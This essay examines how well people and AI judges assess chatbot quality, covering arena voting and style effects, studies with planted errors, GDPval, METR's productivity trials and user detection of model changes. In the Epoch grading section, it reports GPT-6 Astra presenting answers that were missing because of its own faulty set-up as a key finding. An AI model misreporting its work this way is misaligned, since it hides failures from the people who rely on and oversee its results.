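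*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses this design for tone. Participants read someone's account of a personal conflict and say whether they think the writer was in the wrong. They then see two unlabelled responses in random order, the original and a rewrite that sounds more receptive. They rate each from "very bad" to "very good" and say which one the writer would be more likely to listen to. Because participants give their own verdicts first, the researchers can check whether someone likes the gentler version for its tone or because it seems to agree with them. The question about listening also helps distinguish a pleasant response from one that might do some good.

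Tone is hard to change without changing content. "I can see why you were upset, but you should apologise" has a softer tone than "You should apologise", but it also adds a claim. Length is even harder to change on its own, because someone has to decide what counts as filler before cutting it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differed in length, structure or jargon, based on 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, and compared people's choices with those of AI systems. By the study's measure, the rates at which reward models and people preferred the rewritten version differed by about 15 percentage points for structure and more than 50 for jargon. AI judges also favored vague and flattering answers more than people did. People are therefore probably less swayed by these features than the AI systems that often stand in for them.

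A hundred questions can reveal large effects like these, but not the smaller effects found in arenas. Researchers need about 540 votes to reliably detect a 56-to-44 split, the effect of one standard deviation of length in the 2024 votes. They need about 2,900 to detect the 52.6% associated with bold text in the French data. An arena with millions of votes could collect that many quickly by showing some visitors two versions of the same answer. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials.

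Researchers can measure content separately from length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) uses a program to compare the meaning of two answers and estimate how much of the first is covered by the second. If the second covers 90%, the first has 10% unique content. A padded answer would then be long without scoring high on unique content, while a thorough answer would be long and score high. The study's measures overlapped little enough for a regression to distinguish them. The program can't detect whether unique content is irrelevant or false.

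### Whether style belongs in the score

Li and colleagues themselves wrote that human preference depends on how a model says something as well as what it says, and good layout may help readers understand an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped learners remember material and apply it. However, those studies used lessons rather than chatbot answers, and nobody tests arena voters on what they have understood.

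Still, the French data hint that layout helps arena voters too. Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Perhaps bold text helps people find the important part of an answer when they have little else to go on, and matters less once they have seen how each model handles a correction. Or people who keep chatting may differ as voters or in the questions they ask. Because users chose when to stop, we can't distinguish between these explanations from this comparison.

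The best argument for adjusting rankings for style is that formatting is often easy to change. Scale AI showed its users the plain output of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which did not reliably use Markdown when called through the API. Adjusting for Markdown alone lifted o3 from ninth place to fifth. The adjusted rank is more useful to a company building its own product, which could probably get tidy headings from o3 by asking for them in its instructions. It is also more useful to a programmer whose software extracts only one number from each answer. The raw rank is better for someone who reads the model's answers unaltered. Another argument for adjusting is that a ranking that rewards bold text gives developers a reason to train models to use more of it.

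Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side and stating plainly what the adjustment removes. If a model ranks the same in both, its position isn't due to length or Markdown. If it moves thirty places, its rank depends on presentation, but a buyer still has to read some of its answers to find out whether the headings helped organise them.

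## Whether raters can tell that an answer is correct

Style control can remove the effects of length and headings from a ranking, but it doesn't help voters notice which answer is correct. Some researchers have deliberately put errors into answers to measure how well people notice them.

### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 questions of general knowledge and common sense. For each question, it wrote one correct answer, three with factual errors (one minor error, about three minor errors, and about three major errors) and two in faulty English. It wrote each of these at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't contain the requested mistakes.

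The major errors were not subtle. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges were 377 paid online workers, 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts, and two AI models. They compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The table gives the first answer's lead in rating points and, in brackets, the share of comparisons it would be expected to win with that lead, counting a tie as half a win.

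| Comparison | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer against long answer with major errors | 66 (59%) | 270 (83%) | 621 (97%) |
| Long correct answer against short correct answer | 121 (67%) | 133 (68%) | 386 (90%) |
| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors | −55 (42%) | 137 (69%) | 235 (79%) |

The crowd preferred correct facts, but fifty extra words swayed them almost twice as much, so they preferred an answer with three major errors to a correct one half as long. The experts favored length about as much as the crowd did but penalized errors more heavily. For the same pair of long answers, *q* in the sum *q* + *s* + *e* is about 0.4 for the crowd and 1.6 for the experts.

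The experts judged only 200 pairs, so each of their ratings could easily be off by 50 points. The 270-point gap is still secure, but the 137-point gap is less so.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are short or ungrammatical. Their ratings give little support to the claim about grammar. Crowd raters scored long answers with major factual errors (1025) about the same as long answers with bad grammar (1015), and experts scored the ungrammatical answers 216 points higher than the factually wrong ones. The two AI judges did penalise bad grammar more than factual errors.

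Wu and Aji asked the crowd for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, to find out whether workers had missed the errors or had seen them and not minded. On accuracy, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. Workers who noticed the errors would have marked those answers down on accuracy even if they cared more about other things, so most of the crowd probably missed the errors or wasn't reading closely. The site let workers submit a choice after only 20 seconds.

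"Expert" also overstates the second group's qualifications. Its members had a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not have to know anything about the topics, and they spent about two minutes on each pair. Their advantage may come as much from taking more care as from knowing more.

Still, among the longer answers, the crowd's ratings fell as the errors got worse, from 1091 for answers with no errors to 1074, 1032 and 1025. With enough votes, even a weak signal like this can put models in the right order. About 220 votes would reliably show that the correct answer's 59% share was more than luck. But more votes would not help the short correct answer, because new voters would have the same preference for length.

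### Confident wording and long explanations

People may also miss errors because of how a model words them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 texts, most of them by AI models, from 1 to 5. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

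This result may understate how much people care about facts. The workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and a regression underestimates the importance of an error when the marks for it are noisier than those for other errors.

In a second check in the same study, which is harder to explain away, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers written for a different question. The mismatch didn't affect whether the facts were true, and the instructions told workers to judge the facts regardless of the question. The workers still reported more factual errors in these answers. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found errors to support that judgment.

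In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. They then compared the crowd's error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowd missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The crowd also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

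The researchers concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were testing. They also had to leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Even so, the crowd's and the researchers' judgments moved in opposite directions on the same texts, which general leniency among the crowd would not produce. Confident wording apparently adds a constant to *s* and also lowers *q* by making errors harder to see.

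In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the model's probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

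In the same study, Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model was unsure, and people's estimates became more accurate. Tone can therefore help a reader who cannot check the facts, provided that it reflects the model's actual chance of being right, but an arena voter has no way to know whether it does.

### Where votes and tests agree

Despite these results, public votes track capability fairly well. In the early Chatbot Arena data, the crowd agreed with a careful expert nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other. The French arena's unadjusted ratings also correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

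If both sets of scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of that size means that the model with the higher arena rating also has the higher index score in about 75% of random pairs. Many of those pairs are easy to rank, though, because they match a strong model with a weak one. Arena ratings are probably less helpful for choosing between the top five models.

The planted-error results and the arena results conflict less than they seem to. Wu and Aji built answers whose faults were unrelated to their polish. In ordinary use, faulty answers are usually less polished too, because a model that gets its facts wrong often also misunderstands the question or leaves out half the task. A voter who can't check a date can still notice those failures, and so ranks the models correctly for partly incidental reasons. This fails when two models are equally polished and differ only in what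 the voter can't check.

A single index also hides how models differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. On the software tests alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. If programmers voted for Fable and mathematicians for Astra, both groups would be right, even though the programmers would disagree with the index.

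### Professionals with an hour to spend

The most thorough blind comparison, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gave its judges far more time. It collected tasks from people in 44 occupations who had 14 years of experience on average. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Other professionals from the same occupation received the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main results cover 220 tasks, with nine gradings per task for each model.

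These judgments followed capability closely. GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time, compared with 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. The graders also preferred work that o3 and GPT-5 had produced with more reasoning effort. This comparison is useful because writing style should change little within the same model, and the graders could not have known which effort setting had been used.

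Presentation still affected the graders' judgments. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall, and graders judged 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. It did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions and calculating correctly. The reasons graders gave were similar: Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions fully, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting.

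Surface style doesn't explain all of that. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares, which no client would accept. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The arithmetic in the spreadsheets may not have improved, but someone has to fix a broken page before sending it out, so a professional who marks it down is judging the work.

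The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the content. They note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders may also have recognised the human's work. OpenAI's own study ranked a competitor first, which is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison was not quite even because the researchers ran Claude through its consumer app to get its newest file tools.

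Even these graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each pair is better, every grader spots it equally often, and there are no ties, then each grader is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92% of the time. In practice some pairs have no right answer, so a grader probably does better than 82% on clear cases and close to 50% on the rest.

The researchers also asked other experts to review a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. Most often, these experts judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. But in 23% of ratings, the experts judged the model's work better than the human's. A single professional's verdict after an hour's reading is useful, but another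 professional will reverse it fairly often.

Models did best against human experts on tasks of under two hours, and their win rate declined steadily as tasks got longer. So the graders could still see the gap in quality on long tasks, even though they had more to check. That suggests difficulty alone doesn't stop a judge with the right training and enough time from recognizing the better work.

### Two models that tie on an index

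Hand grading can also separate models that automatic tests don't. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

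A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported scores for the successor models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% again and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

Hong, Burnham and Bye don't mention hiding the models' names in the October round, so graders' expectations could have affected the scores. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a checklist leaves less room for a general impression than an overall score does. Also, if Epoch's graders simply favoured Anthropic, Fable 5.1 should have beaten Astra in October, but the two drew level. Expectations about Fable 5.2 in particular could still have contributed. So could chance, because with around 11 tasks, a model that does very badly on two or three loses many points.

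Such grading can catch failures like one from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A visitor who read only the write-up might have found it interesting and voted for it, because the flaw was in the set-up and the write-up gave no sign of it.

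Hong and colleagues warn against taking 65% to mean that the models are most of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Each piece of work would still have needed revision. Their graders were therefore answering a different question from arena voters, who may prefer an answer that nobody could use.

### Feeling faster

The RealHumanEval study of 2024 had programmers solve coding problems with one of several language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat. Programmers got more done with models that scored higher on benchmarks, though the productivity gains were smaller than the gaps in benchmark scores would suggest. The researchers treated how often programmers accepted or copied a model's suggestions as a sign of preference, but this rate did not track how well the programmers performed.

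The best-known result comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

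These developers had expertise and plenty of time, and they could run their code to see whether it worked. But they misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they couldn't check because a developer does each task only once. Their feeling of speed may also have accurately reflected something else, such as less effort.

*GDPval* helps explain how such a mistake can arise. GPT-5 finished a typical task about 90 times faster than a professional, who needed nearly seven hours. But the professional then had to spend about 109 minutes checking the result and, on the researchers' assumptions, redo the whole task whenever the model's work was not better than a human's, which was 61% of the time. Including that time, GPT-5 sped up the work by a factor of only 1.12, and GPT-4o slowed it to 0.87 times its original speed. A user can easily remember the draft that appeared within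 minutes and overlook the hours of checking and repair spread over the rest of the day.

METR's trial tested tools from early 2025, and its result should not be applied to later ones. METR began a larger experiment that August and reported on it in February 2026. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the true speed-up was larger. By then, developers were probably right that AI saved them time, although how much time it saved remained uncertain.

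### When a verdict is worth having

How informative a rater's judgment is depends first on whether the rater can check the work. A programmer can run a function, but anyone who saw only the report would have missed the token budget in Astra's experiment. It also depends on what the check establishes. Running the code can show that it works, but not whether the model saved any time.

Checking an answer properly takes longer than most raters have. In *GDPval*, it took about 27% as long as doing the task. If the same proportion held for a ten-hour task, checking would take about 2.7 hours. The professionals who did the checking in the study were also trained in the occupation they were judging, so the study can't show how much of their reliability came from the time they spent and how much from their training.

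Finally, raters need a difference large enough to see, and whether there is one depends on the question. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, and he knew which model he was using. If he is right, this would help explain why Fable 5.2 entered Arena's text ranking level with the much older Opus 4.6.

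Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on 90% of the questions visitors ask, but wins 80% of the votes on the remaining 10%, which are harder. Its overall share is then 53%, a lead of about 21 Elo points. This assumes voters can recognise the better answer to a hard question. If many of them can't, and the new model wins only 60% of those votes, its lead shrinks to about 7 points. The questions that best separate two strong models are often the ones the fewest visitors can check, so public votes may be least informative on those questions.

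## Whether users notice that a model has changed

Arena voters see both answers on the screen, but someone who uses one chatbot every day has to compare its current answers with their memory of earlier ones, which were usually to different questions. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested how well people make this kind of comparison, using face recognition models instead of chatbots.

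In one study, 252 people each did eight search tasks. Each task showed a portrait from the American Civil War and a ranked list of similar faces, and the participant looked for other photos of the same person. Software chose at random between two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021, without telling the participant which. From the second task on, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous task.

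On the researchers' benchmark, the old model found 54% of the correct matches and the new one 76%. The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed the number of results for both tasks. Participants still got only 48.87% of 1,764 judgments right.

### The detection arithmetic

| | Said "changed" | Said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
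| Model had not changed | 61.62% | 38.38% |

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that participants were better at spotting a change (57% right) than at noticing that nothing had changed (38% right). But someone who says "changed" every time also spots every change, without being able to tell the models apart. Psychologists separate this kind of leaning from real ability with a measure called *d-prime*:

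$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of real changes that people called changes, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-changes that they called changes. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *d'* is the hit rate's position minus the false alarm rate's, which here is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12. A *d'* of 0 means people cannot tell the difference, and a hit rate of 69% with a false alarm rate of 31% would give a *d'* of 1.

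The negative sign means participants said "changed" slightly more often when nothing had changed than when something had. This difference is probably due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0. The overall accuracy implies that about 56% of the pairs were real changes, so a participant who always answered "changed" would have been more accurate than the average participant.

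Nearly every task used a new portrait, so the results would have looked different even with the same model. Participants based their judgments mainly on how accurate each model had seemed. Neither the number of results nor the waiting time, which the researchers extended to 12 seconds in some tasks, had a significant effect.

### How ratings can follow capability unnoticed

After each task, participants rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100. They gave the new model 33.62 on average and the old one 18.32, without knowing which was which.

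The reported test statistic implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a random rating of the new model is higher than a random rating of the old one only about 58% of the time, so one person comparing two tasks would learn very little. The difference is clear with about 1,000 ratings of each model, and a little over 200 of each would usually be enough to detect it.

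Detecting a change is harder still, because participants do not know whether the rating should have gone up or down. Suppose people say "changed" whenever their last two ratings differ by more than 43 points. They would say it after about 60% of real changes and 59% of non-changes. Although the ratings correctly favour the new model on average, they are almost useless for detecting when the model changes.

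Participants could rate the models without knowing what had changed. Their ratings rose by about 24 points with each matching face they found and fell by about 7 points with each face they rejected. Their behaviour also depended on which model they were actually using. With the new model, they spent 17 seconds less on a task and scrolled through 12 fewer results, but believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour.

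Mohanty and colleagues describe the gain in people's own performance as minimal. Participants found 62.6% of the available matches with the new model and 56.1% with the old one, and were no more precise. But these figures count only matches that the model had put in the list. If each model listed the same share of matches in these tasks as it did on the benchmark, people found roughly 30% of all the matches in the database with the old model (56% of 54%) and 48% with the new one. The higher ratings may therefore have reflected a larger improvement than the researchers' comparison suggests.

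### Ten users and their theories

Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits, to keep a diary for two weeks. A button let them switch between the two models, labelled "old" and "new", and each person investigated ten photos. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. The label "new" may have raised their expectations, as the web pages did in the earlier experiment.

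The users developed *folk theories*, informal explanations of how each model worked. One thought the new model was good at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought it looked at hairstyle first. A third believed it could read writing on the photos. Two users found the old model slower, although both models took the same time to return results. One said the old model felt slower because it returned so many more results.

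These users knew there were two models and could switch between them, but they still disagreed about how the models differed. So when many people say that a chatbot has changed, they may be right but mistaken about the cause.

Chatbot users may notice changes more easily than the participants in the main experiment. They have often used the chatbot for months, and it has its own style, which is why many people noticed immediately when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A change that keeps the style the same but leads to slightly more mistakes is closer to the face recognition test.

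### The same models, judged more harshly

People can also notice a decline that has not happened. Chen and colleagues looked for this in blind votes from Chatbot Arena, using the "both are bad" button. Write *Q<sub>A</sub>* and *Q<sub>B</sub>* for the quality that a voter sees in each answer, and *r* for the voter's judging standard. The voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(Q_A, Q_B) < r.$$

If voters reject two unchanged models more often, they may have raised *r*, they may be looking harder and seeing more faults, or the answers may have become worse, perhaps because the questions got harder. Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either of the first two cases, since the votes don't show which of the two happened.

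They took 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of *frozen* models. These were either dated versions that the developer promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, or models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public and fixed. They left out 23 names that could point to a changing model. Their regression was

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \tau \times \text{months since May 2023} + \text{controls} + \text{error},$$

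where BothBad is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own constant α, so a weak pair does not look like a harsh month. The trend τ comes only from changes in the votes on the same pair.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month within the same pair of models. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Users compared most pairs for a much shorter time, and half the votes came from pairs that lasted about two months or less, so the estimate of the long-term rise combines many overlapping pairs. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 points a month.

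### Harder questions, altered models or a new website

Voters may have started asking harder questions, which could explain part of the trend but probably not all of it. The trend fell only to 1.57 points when the researchers adjusted for language, coding, mathematics, seven difficulty tags and conversation length. On easy English questions it was 1.30 points. But the public records contain no text, so nobody could compare votes on the same question, and a yes-or-no tag for "complexity" misses a lot. Still, the researchers calculated that the prompts would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the measured features do before the trend could disappear.

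A frozen model's instructions or settings can also change, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the length of each model's answers stayed stable. Only 8 of 40 models passed a strict test, and the answers of one open model, Llama 3 70B, grew by about 6% a month. Either the settings or the questions must have shifted for some models. For pairs of the eight stable models, the rejection rate rose by 1.16 points a month. This is less than 1.71, but voters also rejected these pairs less often to begin with. Relative to the average rejection rate, the rise is about 10% a month in both cases.

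The website itself changed 56 times during the period. When the researchers compared only votes cast between the same two changes, the trend was still 1.03 points a month. Rejections jumped in the last week of the data, when traffic surged, but without that week the trend was 1.56 points a month.

The change probably did not come only from different people voting. Comparing each voter with their own earlier votes still showed a rise of 1.90 points a month, and comparing the same voter on the same pair showed 2.30. First votes from new voters also became 1.25 points more likely each month to reject a given pair. However, the records identify voters by network address, so one "voter" can be a whole office.

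This evidence suggests that voters became pickier, but it does not show why. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next. Better models in general may have raised their standards over months, but the models on the site improved almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would fit the data equally well.

### Progress that absolute ratings miss

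A rising standard can hide an improvement. Suppose the old model's answers average 6 for quality and the new model's average 7, each with a standard deviation of 1. If people accept answers of 5 or better from the old model in the first year, but want at least a 6 from the new model in the second, they will accept about the same share of answers both years.

| | Rejected in year one (standard 5) | Rejected in year two (standard 6) |
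|---|---|---|
| Old model | 16% | 50% |
| New model | 2% | 16% |

A company that replaces the old model with the new one after a year sees 16% of answers rejected both before and after the switch, and may think it has made no progress. If it keeps the old model, it sees rejections triple and may look for a fault that does not exist. Yet in a direct comparison, the new model's answer is better 76% of the time in either year, because choosing between two answers does not depend on the judging standard.

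Chatbot Arena's real figures are similar. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

In direct comparisons between two frozen models in 2024, voters picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. In the sparser data from 2023, the stronger model's share fell by several points before levelling off.

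Rising user standards can still affect ratings, because some rating methods treat "both are bad" as a tie, as Chen and colleagues did to estimate each model's strength. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and the share of such votes falls from 64% to 50%. Its lead shrinks from about 75 rating points to 58, although nobody's preference between the two models has changed. The models stay in the same order, and a rating method that excludes ties and rejections avoids the problem.

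The researchers also corrected the absolute ratings. For each of 18 frozen models with many votes, they measured how much harsher voters had become towards *other* pairs and subtracted it. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without it, 17 of the 18 models would have appeared to get significantly worse.

### When the complaints were right

In late August 2025, developers posted many examples of Claude writing worse code than before. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving money by weakening the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) confirmed that the answers had become worse and traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

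The first fault, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August spread it further. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program for a chip. This fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

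About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as describing a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

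Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In an earlier notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company denied ever lowering quality on purpose and thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults. Outsiders cannot check that denial, but the faults are enough to explain the complaints. Users had correctly noticed a decline, and some had a folk theory about its cause.

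It happened again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Claude Code began to use less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits. Anthropic told users about this in the program, and reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
- From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
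- On 16 April, a new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

The company had tested the word limit for weeks without seeing a problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one test. Length usually counts as surface style, but here an instruction to write less also lowered the model's performance.

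OpenAI's findings about its coding tool Codex were less definite. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline, but did find several smaller ones and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features. Complaints like these can be partly right, and users' rising expectations may add to them.

### Repeated tests and flipped answers

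One person's experience is a poor way to tell whether a model has changed. If a chatbot's success rate falls from 80% to 75%, a user would need to record about 860 tasks before the change and 860 after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Testing the model on the same questions each time, with a fixed answer key, is more efficient.

A model's test score can change even when the model has not. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and small differences in rounding can change an answer even when the model is set to avoid randomness. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. When they changed the hardware or software in ways that should have made no difference, up to 2.8% flipped.

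Their method, based on a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the flipped answers. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the earlier model got right, and *c* the number that only the later one did. If quality has not changed, each flip is equally likely to be a loss (right to wrong) or a gain (wrong to right). The test calculates the probability of at least *b* losses in *b* + *c* flips under that assumption.

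Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions in March and again in June. It loses 260 correct answers and gains 200, so its score falls by 0.6 percentage points. The model has very probably become worse, because if losses and gains were equally likely, 260 or more of the 460 changes would be losses only about 0.3% of the time. Treating the two results as separate samples would miss this decline, since for a model that scores around 50% the margin of error would be more than a point.

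The number of flipped answers alone is a bad guide to whether a model has got worse. Kübler and colleagues compared two ways of storing numbers less precisely in Llama 3.1 8B, which makes the model cheaper to run. Each method flipped about 9% of answers. Gains and losses balanced under one method, but under the other the score fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain.

On a larger model, they detected a drop of 0.29 points using about 20,000 questions. That result is less certain than the others. They report a decline if any of three versions of the test gives a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, which can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

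This limit helps explain how a company can miss a fault. Suppose misrouted requests are 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by only 0.16 points, which even this test would probably miss. If it affects 16%, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is easy to see provided the test questions go through the same servers as users' requests. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

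A fixed test shows whether the model has changed, but not whether users' standards have. To check their standards too, a company could save some answers from March and mix them, unlabelled, with new answers to the same questions in June. If people reject the March answers more often in June than they did in March, their standards have risen. If they rate the June answers below the March ones in the same session, the model has declined. Both can be true at once. Chen and colleagues suggest such fixed questions and answers as a stricter reference than frozen models, which still have to answer new questions.

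### Updates without notice

People outside an AI company often cannot tell which version of its model they are testing. Chen and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT in which the March and June 2023 versions of the same named model behaved differently on several tasks. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes that affect users but that no public record ties to a named version and date. Such a change may be in the model itself, its hidden instructions, its safety filters, or the software that decides which model answers.

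All nine AI developers examined offer version names to programmers, but only two publish a full list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. It recorded these in its release notes, but someone who tested "deepseek-chat" in January and again in June without reading the notes could easily have mistaken a new model for a decline in the old one.

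Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and a service for programmers say which dated version the chatbot is using at a given moment. Testing the service for programmers doesn't reliably show whether the chatbot has changed. During the spring 2026 problems, Anthropic's service for programmers worked normally, so an outsider who tested Claude there would have found no decline and might have told Claude Code users that they were imagining it.

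Terms of service can also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting it. For five of those six, they base this on general clauses against building competing products, which might or might not apply to a researcher testing a model with a list of questions.

Testers must trust that even a dated version name still refers to the same model and settings, because they cannot confirm it. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, as having solved much of this problem. Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester who records the code can put the same questions to exactly the same version months later.

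## Blind comparisons of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

When users complain about a new model, a blind comparison with the one it replaced can show whether they dislike its answers or something else about the change. Three such comparisons from 2025 set GPT-4o against later OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 (released in February) and GPT-5 (released in August). The newer models did better on benchmarks, but many people who judged unlabelled answers chose GPT-4o's.

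### Five comic prompts

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, on 27 February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had tried it for a few days beforehand and wrote in his launch post on X that he had looked forward to it for about two years. He expected little progress in mathematics or code, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason before answering, but he expected better humour, analogies and creative writing.

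Karpathy chose five amusing prompts that call for those skills. He posted each one with an answer from each model, followed by a poll on which was better, and promised to reveal the models' identities after eight hours. *GPT-4.5: Next big leap or overpriced mess?* (2025) gives the results:

| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A conversation in which GPT-4.5 roasts GPT-4 | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
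| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
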